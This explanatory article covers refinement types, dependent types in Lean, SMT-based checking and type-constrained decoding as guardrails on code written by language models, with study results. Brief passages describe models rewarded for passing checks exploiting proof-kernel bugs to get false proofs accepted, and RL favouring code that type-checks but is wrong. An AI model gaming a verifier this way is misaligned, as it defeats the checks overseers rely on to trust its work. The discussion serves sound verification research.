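# Refinement and dependent types as guardrails on code written by language models

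## What type checkers can guarantee, and why stronger guarantees are harder to check

A type system sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as integers, strings and lists, and fixes which operations each kind allows. In a language with static types, such as Java, Rust or Haskell, the compiler checks these rules before the program runs and rejects any program that breaks them. Ordinary static types rule out simple mistakes, such as dividing a number by a word. Refinement types and dependent types are stronger. A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type, so that a function can, for example, accept only integers greater than zero. A dependent type can refer to the program's values, which lets programmers state almost any mathematical property of their code and prove it in the same language.

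Refinement and dependent types are both older than language models. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, trace the idea of adding logical conditions to types back to work on the language LISP in 1976, and the name to a paper by Freeman and Pfenning in 1991. For decades few people outside research used such types, largely because the conditions and proofs took so much labour to write. They are now also used as guardrails, which are checks that code generated by a language model must pass before anyone accepts or runs it.

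One reason to have machines check code is that AI can write it faster than people can read it. By February 2026, Google and Microsoft had each reported that AI generated 25 to 30% of their new code, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The same essay describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, and notes that nobody was formally verifying the result. If a machine checks the code against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, people need to review only the specification, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) argues.

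A type checker applies the same rules to code regardless of who wrote it. A human reviewer may read an experienced colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's, and a model's code often looks like the work of an experienced colleague. The developers of Lean, a programming language in which people also write and check mathematical proofs, similarly argue that it does not matter who produced a proof if a small trustworthy program can check it.

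Tests, like type checks, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. But a type check covers every input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* points out that if the developer and the model both forget the empty list, the tests pass and the code stays broken.

The check can run while the model is still writing. Models produce code in small pieces called tokens, and constrained decoding rules out, at each step, any token that would break a formal rule. More often, the check runs on finished code, and the model uses the compiler's error messages to try again until the code passes. A check can also run just before the code is executed. This matters for an AI agent that writes a script and would otherwise immediately run it on somebody's files. At that point, a type system can also limit which effects the script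 may perform, such as opening a network connection.

### A list lookup with an ordinary type

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the middle element of a list. Programs usually number list positions from zero, so a list of five elements has positions 0 to 4, with the middle at position 2. Halving the length and rounding down gives 2, and the model writes:

```
middle(xs) = get(xs, length(xs) / 2)
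```

Here `get` fetches the element at a given position, or index. In an ordinary type system it has this type, where α stands for whatever type the elements have:

```
get : list(α), int → α
```

The checker accepts `middle` because half the length, rounded down, is an integer. It would reject `get(xs, "two")` but accept `get(xs, -7)`, since −7 is also an integer. The type `int` also cannot expose a fault in `middle`. When the list is empty, `middle` tries to read position 0, which does not exist. Depending on the language, the program then stops with an error or reads memory that belongs to something else.

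### Refinement types and the solver behind them

A refinement type narrows the index to the positions that exist:

```
get : xs:list(α), int{v | 0 ≤ v and v < length(xs)} → α
```

The part after the bar is the refinement, and `v` stands for the value being restricted. Jhala and Vazou give the array version of this contract. The condition on the index is a precondition, which must hold before a call, and a condition on the result is a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it returns. For example, the postcondition of their array-size function is that the result equals the array's length and is not negative.

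At every call the checker compares the type of the supplied value with the type that the function requires. For ordinary types it is enough that both are `int`. For refinement types it applies a subtyping rule:

```
int{v | p} is a subtype of int{v | q} in context Γ
    when, for every v,  Γ and p  ⇒  q
```

The context Γ holds the facts the checker has collected about the variables in scope. The condition p describes the value the program supplies, and q is the condition the function requires that value to meet. If Γ and p together imply q, the call is safe. This implication is a verification condition, which is a logical formula generated from a program and its specification. If the formula is true, the program meets the specification.

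For `middle`, write n for the length of the list and v for the index. The context contributes 0 ≤ n, because no list has negative length. The index is n/2 rounded down, and whole-number arithmetic expresses this as 2v ≤ n ≤ 2v + 1. The function `get` imposes 0 ≤ v and v < n. The verification condition is therefore:

```
for all integers n and v:
    0 ≤ n  and  2v ≤ n ≤ 2v + 1    ⇒    0 ≤ v  and  v < n
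```

The formula is false when n = 0 and v = 0, because everything to the left of the arrow holds but 0 < 0 does not. These values correspond to an empty list, which has no element at position 0. The checker therefore rejects `middle`.

Refinement checkers find such values with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any values can make a formula true. The formula may concern numbers, arrays and similar data. An implication holds for all values exactly when no values make its left side true and its right side false, so the checker gives the solver the left side together with the negation of the right side. A solution is a counterexample, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the verification condition holds.

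Now suppose the condition is 0 < n instead of 0 ≤ n, so that the list has at least one element. The right side can fail only if v < 0 or v ≥ n. One component of the solver picks an alternative, and an arithmetic component tests it. If v < 0, then v ≤ −1 because v is an integer, so n ≤ 2v + 1 ≤ −1, which contradicts 0 < n. If v ≥ n, then 2n ≤ 2v ≤ n, so n ≤ 0, which is also a contradiction. Since both alternatives fail, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the checker accepts the call.

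The model therefore has to get 0 < n into the context. It can make this a precondition of `middle`, and each caller must then satisfy its own verification condition. Or it can test for the empty list inside the function and return a default value in that case. Refinement checkers add the outcome of a test to the context of each branch, so the lookup in the non-empty branch passes.

Some type systems also let the programmer leave a check until the program runs. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) describes one such system, Ranger, which writes the type of a valid index as `[0..<length]` and checks it in the same way. When the proof is impractical, for example because a complicated chain of tests guards the access, the programmer can mark the index so that the program checks the bound as it runs. This weakens the guarantee, since the fault can now surface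 during execution, though at a known place.

In each case, the model or a person wrote a condition in a function's signature and the solver did the arithmetic, so nobody wrote a proof. Many systems also infer the conditions on intermediate values, so most annotations are in the signatures.

### Types that carry the length

With a dependent type, the length becomes part of the list's type. Lean's library calls such a list a vector. `Vector α 3` is the type of vectors with exactly three elements of type α, and `Vector α n` covers any length n. *Indexed Families*, in Functional Programming in Lean, defines a version called `Vect` with two clauses. The empty vector has type `Vect α 0`, and adding one element to the front of a vector of type `Vect α n` gives a vector of type `Vect α (n + 1)`. Every vector is built this way, so the length in its type always matches its number of elements.

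The lookup function, as LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean's library, displays it, takes a vector of length n and an index of type `Fin n`. The type `Fin n` has exactly n members, the numbers from 0 to n − 1. It contains no wrong index for a vector of length n, and `Fin 0` has no members at all. The middle function can have this type:

```
middle : Vector α (n + 1) → α
```

For every natural number n, n + 1 is not zero, so the type checker rejects any call on an empty vector. Inside the function, the program has to build a member of `Fin (n + 1)`, which consists of a number and a proof that the number is less than n + 1. Here the number is (n + 1)/2, so the proof must establish (n + 1)/2 < n + 1. The SMT solver settled the same inequality above, but here the proof is an object inside the program. Lean can automatically find easy proofs like this one. If the length is known only at run time,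 for example because the list comes from a file, the program tests whether it is zero. In the branch where it is not, the program has a proof that the length is nonzero and can pass it on.

Including a list's length in its type also catches mistakes unrelated to lookup. *Indexed Families* gives an example of a function that should produce a list of n copies of a value but mistakenly adds two copies at each step. Lean accepts the function when it uses plain lists but rejects it when it uses vectors, because the result is one element longer than its type allows.

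Joining two vectors shows where the work comes in. The type of the joining function is easy to read:

```
append : Vector α n → Vector α m → Vector α (n + m)
```

To accept a definition of `append`, Lean must check that the resulting vector has length n + m. When the first vector is empty, n is 0 and the natural result is the second vector, which has length m. The type requires length 0 + m. *Pitfalls of Programming with Dependent Types*, in Functional Programming in Lean, shows that Lean rejects this definition as it stands, even though the two lengths are equal. The type checker compares types by evaluating the expressions in them, and Lean defines addition by cases on the second number: x + 0 is x, and x + (k + 1) is (x + k) + 1. In 0 + m, the second number is an unknown m, so neither case applies and evaluation can't reduce the expression to m.

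The programmer can fix this by proving that 0 + m = m for every m. For m = 0, Lean can check the equation by evaluation. For m = k + 1, the expression 0 + (k + 1) evaluates to (0 + k) + 1, which equals k + 1 if 0 + k = k is already established. The programmer writes this argument as a short recursive function and applies it to the type of the second vector, and Lean then accepts the empty case. Checking also gets stuck on addition when the first vector has at least one element. That case needs a similar proof that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, and with both proofs Lean accepts the definition. Lean thus has two notions of equality. The checker establishes definitional equality by evaluation alone. Propositional equality is the ordinary mathematical kind, and the program must supply a proof of it.

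The same method works for statements about properties other than length. In a dependent type theory, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a program has the type "a function that takes a list and returns a sorted list with the same elements" only if it comes with a proof that it sorts. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants based on this kind of theory. People or programs write the proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. Search procedures and language models can generate proofs by any method, because the kernel's check alone determines whether a proof is accepted.

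The boundary between refinement and dependent types is less sharp in practice than in textbooks. Jhala and Vazou's tutorial ends with refinement types that express proofs as programs. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the programming-language researcher Alcides Fonseca notes that LiquidHaskell, a refinement checker for Haskell, can be as expressive as Lean, and that a Lean user who relies only on one automatic proof procedure needs about as little effort as a user of refinement types. In ordinary use, the difference is whether a solver or the code's author supplies the proofs.

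### The limits on automatic checking

More expressive types are harder to check, partly for mathematical reasons. A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour is undecidable, unless all programs have the property or none does.

No checker can determine exactly, for every program, whether the program will ever look up a list position that does not exist. For any program P that uses no lists, we can write a new program that runs P and then looks up position 0 in an empty list. The new program makes the error if and only if P finishes, so an exact checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P.

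An automatic checker that always gives a result must therefore accept some programs that break the property or reject some that have it. A sound checker never makes the first error, and a complete checker never makes the second. A guardrail needs to be sound because an unsound one can let through the programs it is meant to stop. Type checkers therefore give up completeness and reject some programs that would have run correctly. The programmer or model then has to rewrite the code or supply more information. This is a nuisance for a person, but less of a problem when a model writes the code and can try again in seconds.

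A checking method that is sound for most languages can be unsound for another. *Refinement Types For Haskell*, by Vazou, Seidel and colleagues, shows this with a Haskell program that defines a value n through a function that never returns, then divides by zero without using n. The standard method accepts the program. A function that never returns satisfies any postcondition, even "false", because it never produces a result that could violate it. Once "false" is among the solver's assumptions, it can prove anything, including that the division is safe. In most languages this does no harm, because the program computes n first and loops forever before it reaches the division. Haskell computes a value only when the program needs it, so it skips n and crashes. LiquidHaskell therefore uses facts about a variable only when it can prove that the variable's computation terminates. On more than 10,000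 lines of widely used libraries, it proved that 96% of recursive functions terminate, with about 1.7 lines of extra annotation per 100 lines of code.

Refinement systems stay automatic by limiting what a condition can express. In Jhala and Vazou's system, conditions can use linear arithmetic (adding variables, multiplying them by fixed numbers and comparing the results) along with "and", "or" and "not". They can also use other functions, such as `length`, but the solver assumes only that equal inputs to these functions give equal outputs. For this logic, the solver's algorithm always finishes with the right answer, though not always quickly.

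A solver can no longer guarantee an answer for every formula once formulas can multiply two integer variables. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. A solver can still attempt formulas with products and often succeeds, but on some it will run forever or give up. A checker that keeps to linear arithmetic avoids this problem but rejects some safe programs. For example, a list of length a·a + 1, where a is an integer, is never empty, so taking its middle element is safe. A checker that treats a·a as an unknown integer rejects the call, because a value of −1 would make the list empty.

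Quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists", cause similar trouble. To say that a list is in ascending order, a programmer would naturally write that for all positions i and j, if i comes before j, then the element at i is no greater than the element at j. Linear arithmetic with quantifiers is decidable, but adding functions such as `get` or `length` makes it undecidable unless the quantifiers are restricted. The verification languages Dafny and F* allow unrestricted quantifiers and rely on the solver's heuristics to choose which cases to try. Jhala and Vazou exclude them, because they want a program's acceptance to depend on the language's rules and not on which solver or solver version is used. When a check fails, the programmer can then look for the cause in the program or its annotations.

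Dependent type theories let types contain arbitrary functions but require the author to supply proofs. To check a proof, the kernel has to decide whether two types are definitionally equal. If every evaluation terminates, it can evaluate both types fully and compare the results, which is why such systems require functions used in types and proofs to terminate. *On Equivalence and Canonical Forms in the LF Type Theory* proves that definitional equality is decidable for LF, a small dependent type theory, and builds a type-checking algorithm on that result.

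Even when type checking is decidable, it can take a very long time. *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory* (2021) notes that equality in the typed lambda calculus, the core of these languages, is not elementary recursive, which means that no tower of exponentials 2^(2^(…^n)) of fixed height bounds the worst-case running time. Proofs that people write stay far from the worst case, but the same paper identifies this comparison of types as the main performance bottleneck in such provers. It proposes a theory without definitional equality, where the user must justify every computation step with a proof. The Lean Language Reference describes Lean's implemented equality test as sound but incomplete, so the kernel can fail to recognise two equal types as equal.

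Proof search in an expressive dependent type theory is undecidable, even though proof checking is decidable. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof if the statement has one. If the statement has none, the search never ends, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a given search will end.

Until recently, that difference largely determined which tool a project could use. Fonseca, writing in November 2026, had spent a year recommending liquid types, a form of refinement type whose conditions can be checked automatically. His reasons were that the solver writes the proofs and that very few people had the skill and time to fully verify a large project. He now doubts that recommendation because frontier models have become so good at producing proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach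 and Conejero, 2026) describes a working pipeline in which tools translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, AI provers write the proofs that the code meets its specification, and the Lean kernel checks every proof. Philipp goes further by having AI agents write all the code, all the proofs and the checkers.

A capable model makes proofs easier to find, but it is still an algorithm, so the undecidability results apply to it. There will always be correct programs for which it finds no proof, and a failure alone does not show whether the program is wrong, the proof is too hard or no proof exists. This is tolerable for a guardrail because a wrong guess wastes only time and computing power. Fonseca expects that waste to matter again if running models becomes more expensive, which would make the cheaper, less expressive types appealing again.

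### What a checked proof rests on

An accepted proof guarantees what readers think it does only if the trusted base is correct. The trusted base consists of the checker, the specification, the compiler, the runtime system, and any model of the machine the proof depends on. An error in any of these can make a false guarantee look true.

For a checker that relies on an SMT solver, the trusted base includes the solver and the translation from programs into formulas, both of which are large. Philipp cites a record of dozens of soundness bugs in z3, a widely used solver, and found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers during the project. An "unsatisfiable" answer is hard to audit because it means that no counterexample exists, so there are no values to plug in and check.

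Philipp's remedy is an extended version of z3 that writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. A small checker, itself proved correct, then verifies the certificate line by line. For arithmetic, a line gives the multipliers that combine a set of inequalities into a contradiction. In the middle-element example, doubling v ≥ n and adding n ≥ 2v and n ≥ 1 gives 0 ≥ 1, which a program can confirm by simple arithmetic. Philipp reports certificates for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 packages of Rust code. The result still depends on trusting several things, which Philipp lists, including a proof assistant's kernel, two compilers, some file-reading code and the human review of specifications.

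A proof assistant starts with much less to trust, but kernels have bugs too. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly for speed, and introduced some bugs. Carneiro responded by writing a second, independent checker in Lean itself, so that he could formally prove the checker correct. It could check all of Lean's mathematics library, running 20% to 50% slower than the Lean 4 kernel, and he had begun the proof.

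Such bugs matter more when a model writes the proofs. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to stumble on a flaw in the kernel, but training that rewards a model for passing the check would also reward it for finding one. Philipp's design assumes that agents may find such flaws. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends several layers of defence. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool named comparator compiles the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement and uses no axioms (statements assumed without proof) beyond a permitted set, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels.

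Bugs found in 2026 tested those layers. In July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of "false" accepted, and with it any theorem. The exploit worked even under comparator. One of the independent kernels, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. A later release fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of "false", all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them using the company's internal models. Each required deliberately constructed input. The developers fixed all of these bugs, and several kernels are still much harder to fool than one, but the findings bear out Philipp's assumption that AI systems can carry out this kind of search.

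No number of kernels helps with a mistake in the specification. Go back to `middle` and suppose that the model, after a few rejections, submits this:

```
middle(xs) = get(xs, 0)
```

Suppose a function is meant to return the middle element of a non-empty list but always returns the first, at index 0. The refinement checker accepts it because the types require only a valid index, and 0 ≤ 0 and 0 < length(xs) both hold. Lean also accepts a version for vectors, with the type `Vector α (n + 1) → α`. The function never reads outside the list, but it returns the wrong element whenever the middle element differs from the first. To exclude it, somebody has to state that the result is the element at position length/2. A checker will then enforce that as strictly as it enforced the bounds.

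Even then, somebody has chosen what "middle" means. In a list of four elements, the rule picks position 2, the third element, though the second is equally close to the middle. If the person who asked for the function wanted the median of some measurements, the list must be sorted first, which the specification doesn't require. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, treats whether a specification fits its purpose as entirely separate from whether a program meets the specification, and doubts that a programming language can do much about the fit, since that depends on the world outside the program. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that for a messy real application, the full specification is often longer and harder to write than the code.

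## TypeScript types enforced while the model writes

TypeScript adds static types to JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. A programmer can write `text: string` to declare that a variable holds text, and the compiler rejects code that treats it as a number. These types have no conditions attached, so they guarantee less than the refinement and dependent types described above, but they are simple enough that a program can check them on unfinished code and steer the model while it writes.

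Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, tested six open-weight models and found that, on average, 94% of the compile errors in the generated TypeScript came from type checking and only 6% from syntax. Earlier constrained decoding for general-purpose languages enforced only syntax, so even a perfect version could have prevented few of these errors.

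### Checking a program that is not finished

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Type-constrained decoding adds a test after each draw:

```
repeat:
    draw a token t from the model's probabilities
    if text + t can still grow into a well-typed program:
        append t
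    otherwise:
        set the probability of t to zero and draw again
until the model stops and the program is complete and well typed
```

The text starts as the beginning of some valid program and remains one after every accepted token. If generation finishes, the result must therefore compile. When a token is rejected, drawing another takes little compute because the model has already computed all the probabilities. With the smallest model tested, the first token drawn was accepted 99.4% of the time.

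An ordinary compiler cannot perform this test, because it judges complete programs and rejects almost anything half-written. Suppose a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text represents an integer. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has got this far:

```
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects a string, but in the partial line `parseInt(num`, `num` is a number. Without constraints, Meta's CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but a type error. A checker has to reject the comma without rejecting the partial line itself, because the model can still complete it correctly as `parseInt(num.toString())`.

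Mündler and colleagues enforce TypeScript's types during generation with a prefix automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records the current position in the grammar, the variables declared so far with their types, and the type that the current expression must have when complete. Half-written text is often ambiguous, so the automaton keeps every state that fits the text so far. For example, if the program has a number called `x` and a string called `xy`, the letter `x` could be the whole first name or the start of the second.

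In a prefix automaton, every reachable state has some route to a finished, valid program, so the text so far is acceptable exactly when at least one state remains. The designers build the automaton from smaller ones for names, literals and operators, combining them by sequence, choice and repetition in ways that preserve this property.

To preserve it for types as well, the checker has to know whether an expression of one type can still become an expression of another. It searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the edges are operations. For the line above, the search starts at `number` and finds this path:

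```
number  --(.toString)-->  () => string  --(call)-->  string
```

The middle type describes a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. The checker allows `.toString` because a path exists, and CodeLlama generated it.

The graph is infinite because operations can produce ever more deeply nested function types. For example, every function `f` has a method `f.valueOf` that returns `f`, so `f.valueOf` is a function that returns a function, and `f.valueOf.valueOf` adds another layer. The search therefore skips a type that is more deeply nested than both the starting type and the goal, unless that type leads to a basic type not yet seen. With this rule, the search always stops and never reports a path that does not exist, but it can miss a real one. The checker is therefore sound but incomplete, and it sometimes rejects valid code.

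Most of the incompleteness, however, arises because the researchers' checker covers only part of TypeScript. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the TypeScript compiler. It leaves out programmer-defined classes and types, enumerations, nearly all imports, and calls to functions that appear later in the file.

### Fewer compile errors, and slightly more correct programs

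Mündler and colleagues tested the method on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B ("B" means billions of parameters). When the models wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python, type constraints cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The median time to write a function rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

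Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass the tests, rose by much less, with relative gains of 3.5% for writing functions and 5.0% for translating them. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The relative gain was 37% for repairing code that did not compile, a task the models did badly on without constraints.

One of the successes shows that a type rule can help with more than types. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a `return` inside a loop and nothing after it. For some inputs the loop never runs, so the function would return no number. The checker required the function to return some number and would not let it end there, so the model added `return 1`, which was a sensible value.

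Some constrained programs still failed to compile because the model never finished writing them. After the checker blocked a token, the model sometimes repeated similar fragments until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. In one case, the checker blocked CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number. The model called `toString` instead and then kept adding string operations to the same line.

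### The same checker applied to every program

A year later, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues ran the same checker with the same six models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026). They used three temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) and repeated each run ten times. This produced about 57,000 HumanEval programs from all six models and 47,000 MBPP programs from the weakest and strongest.

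Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in every configuration except two, where the difference was not statistically significant. At the lowest temperature, 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. Constraints raised the compile rate mainly for the weaker models. CodeLlama's rate rose from 85.5% to 92.0% at temperature 1.0, but Qwen's fell from 98.1% to 90.9% at 0.1.

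The studies differ mainly in which programs they constrained. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without constraints, and regenerated it under constraints only if it did not compile. Since a program that does not compile passes no tests, the constrained score could not fall below the unconstrained one. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from its first token, including those that would have compiled anyway.

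Both studies tested all six models on HumanEval at temperature 1.0, so their results are easy to compare. The figures are percentages of programs that pass the tests:

| Model | Mündler and colleagues: free | Constrained after a failure | Biagiola and colleagues: free | Constrained always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
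| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |

The unconstrained scores agree to within three points, so the disagreement comes from the constrained runs. Mündler and colleagues chose their procedure to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. This is reasonable for programs that already compile, since such a checker would have accepted every token in them. People could also use the procedure in practice by generating code without constraints, running the real compiler, and turning on the constraints only after a failure.

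The constrained method gives failed programs a second attempt that the unconstrained baseline never gets, and a second attempt alone would fix some of them. In the published examples, however, the two versions of each program are identical until close to the first error, which suggests that the constraint itself accounts for much of the improvement.

### How an incomplete checker leads a model astray

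Biagiola and colleagues attribute the harm to the checker rejecting valid programs. They collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written for HumanEval without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The partial checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

In one of these programs, the model had to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, it called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it later in the file, which TypeScript permits. Under constraints, the checker allowed the letters `is`, because the built-in function `isNaN` starts with them, but blocked `isP`, because no existing function name started that way. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, and later defined an unused helper called `isN`. The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other runs, the same restriction sent the model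 into a loop.

The checker does this damage because it considers only whether a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is. To sample from the model's own distribution over acceptable programs, the decoder would have to weight each token like this:

```
P(t | text, program acceptable)  ∝  p(t | text) × P(acceptable ending | text + t)
```

Here p is the model's ordinary probability for the token. Constrained decoding replaces the last factor with 1 if any acceptable ending exists and with 0 if none does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives `is` a probability of 90% and gives the other 10% to a token that starts an inline palindrome test, which the checker would accept. Suppose also that 99% of the continuations after `is` call `isPalindrome`. Constrained decoding still picks `is` 90% of the time and then has to write `isNaN`. Generating whole programs and discarding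 the unacceptable ones would instead give `is` a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for the inline test, so about 92% of the surviving programs would contain the inline test.

The researchers measured this effect by calculating how improbable each finished program was under the model's probabilities. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less probable on an average of 22% of problems, and those that ran out of time or tokens were extremely improbable. On problems that both methods solved, their programs were almost equally probable.

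About seven of the ten points that Qwen lost at temperature 0.1 correspond instead to programs that no longer compiled, because generation ran out of time or tokens or the research prototype crashed. A sturdier implementation would presumably recover some of those points.

### Fitting the model to the checker, or the checker to the language

One remedy is to train the model to avoid features that the checker doesn't support. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each program that passed the partial checker and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, the share of programs written without constraints that the checker accepted rose from 72% to 92%. Qwen's score with constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the trained model scored without them.

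For Gemma, the gap narrowed because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, while the constrained score barely moved, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The reward did not depend on solving the problem, and the researchers suspect that it favoured programs that type-check but do the wrong thing. The training problems also came from the same two benchmarks as the evaluation, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

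The other remedy is to make the checker complete. Nobody has done this for TypeScript's types, so Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and checked only its syntax. With a complete checker, the share of generated files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 62.5% either way because it already made almost no syntax errors.

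They then removed features from the checker one at a time. Forbidding comments made no difference. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because generation timed out. The strongest of the three models had the largest drop, so a more capable model does not necessarily perform better with an incomplete checker.

Even with a complete checker, token-by-token filtering never goes back to change earlier code, and it gives the model no explanation of the error. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Rust, a language with strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. In its example, a model writes a line that makes any later use of a variable called `tag` illegal, and then starts to use `tag`. The right fix is to change the earlier line, but the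 checker can block only the next token.

Other systems check larger pieces and allow revision. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) let the model write a whole statement or block, then convert the unfinished program into a form the real TypeScript compiler can read and run the compiler on it. If the compiler reports an error, the system deletes the faulty piece and shows the model the message. If the same error returns, it deletes a larger piece. The researchers tested this by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, convert 150 JavaScript programs to TypeScript. With their system, 46.0% of the programs passed the final type and annotation checks, compared with 33.3% for a method that had the same token budget but showed errors only after the model had finished. The programs came without tests, so the experiment does not show whether they behaved the same after conversion.

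### Building the program from its typing proof

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyFLow*, object to constrained decoding on different grounds: it throws out badly typed programs but teaches the model nothing about types. In their system, the model does not write program text at all. It chooses typing rules, the formal rules by which a checker assigns types, and each choice fills in part of the program. Take the task of writing a function that returns its input unchanged and applying it to the value `true`. The construction runs roughly like this:

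```
goal:            a program p of some type t
apply rule:      p  = p1 p2         need p1 : a → t  and  p2 : a
function rule:   p1 = λx : a. p3    need p3 : t, given x : a
variable rule:   p3 = x             so t = a
constant rule:   p2 = true          so a = bool
result:          (λx : bool. x) true
```

The notation `λx : a. p3` stands for a function that takes an input x of type a and returns p3. By the last step, the model has built both the program and a proof that it is well typed. The system also shows the model the current goal at every step, so the model does not have to work out from distant code which variables are available.

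The researchers trained models of 220 million and 2 billion parameters on a subset of Java and on SuFu, a small research language. On SuFu, the larger model's compile error rate fell from 61% to zero, and the share of problems it solved on its first answer rose from 29.3% to 43.1%. On Java, compile errors fell from 15.2% to 3.1% and first-answer success rose from 17.9% to 23.2%. Each test set had only about 60 problems, so one problem changes a score by more than a percentage point.

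The SuFu results also offer only limited support for the idea that the model learns types better this way. With all checks switched off, the smaller model got 24.1% of problems right at the first attempt, the same as an ordinary model writing text, and 74% of its programs failed to compile. Most of the improvement appeared when the researchers turned on the rule that discards badly typed steps, which is itself a constraint. The method also needs a full set of typing rules for the language and a model retrained to use them, and nobody has yet built either for TypeScript.

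### Frontier models

None of these experiments enforces TypeScript types on a frontier model. The largest model that Mündler et al. or Biagiola et al. ran under type constraints has 34 billion parameters, and all six models they ran this way date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers can't apply the method to closed models because it needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and the companies that sell access to these models return only the chosen tokens. A provider could run the type checker on its own servers, where some providers already constrain output to a given data format.

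The closest evidence concerns Rust, for which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a tool that completes a half-written program with placeholders and passes it to the real compiler. They made the opposite choice from type-constrained decoding. Their tool is meant never to reject a program that the model could still complete, but it may not immediately detect one that can't be completed. When the tool finds an error, the message is given to the model, which starts again. This works with closed models because the tool needs only their text.

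The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One task was to translate C libraries to Rust, using 20 difficult cases that remained after Opus and GPT had solved about 80 of 100 without help. Without feedback, Opus's code failed to compile 51.8% of the time. That fell to 7.5% when Opus received compiler messages after each finished attempt, and to 2.6% when it also received them while writing. The share of translations that passed their tests rose from 32.0% to 61.0% and then to 62.3%.

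Frontier models therefore still make many compile errors on hard tasks in a strict language, but feedback on the finished code fixes most of them. When such a model writes TypeScript, running the standard compiler and returning its errors to the model is better supported than type-constrained decoding. Support for type-constrained decoding is strongest with small open models, and even then only as a second attempt after unconstrained generation has failed.

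### What a compiled TypeScript program can still do

In the experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, 91.8% of the programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints for HumanEval at temperature 0.1 compiled, but only 35.7% passed the tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 98.1% and 82.3%. The compiler can check that a function with return type `boolean` returns true or false, but that type doesn't specify which value is correct.

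TypeScript does not even exclude every error that its types appear to exclude. Here is the function from the previous section that returns the middle element of a list:

```
function middle(xs: number[]): number {
  return xs[Math.floor(xs.length / 2)];
}
```

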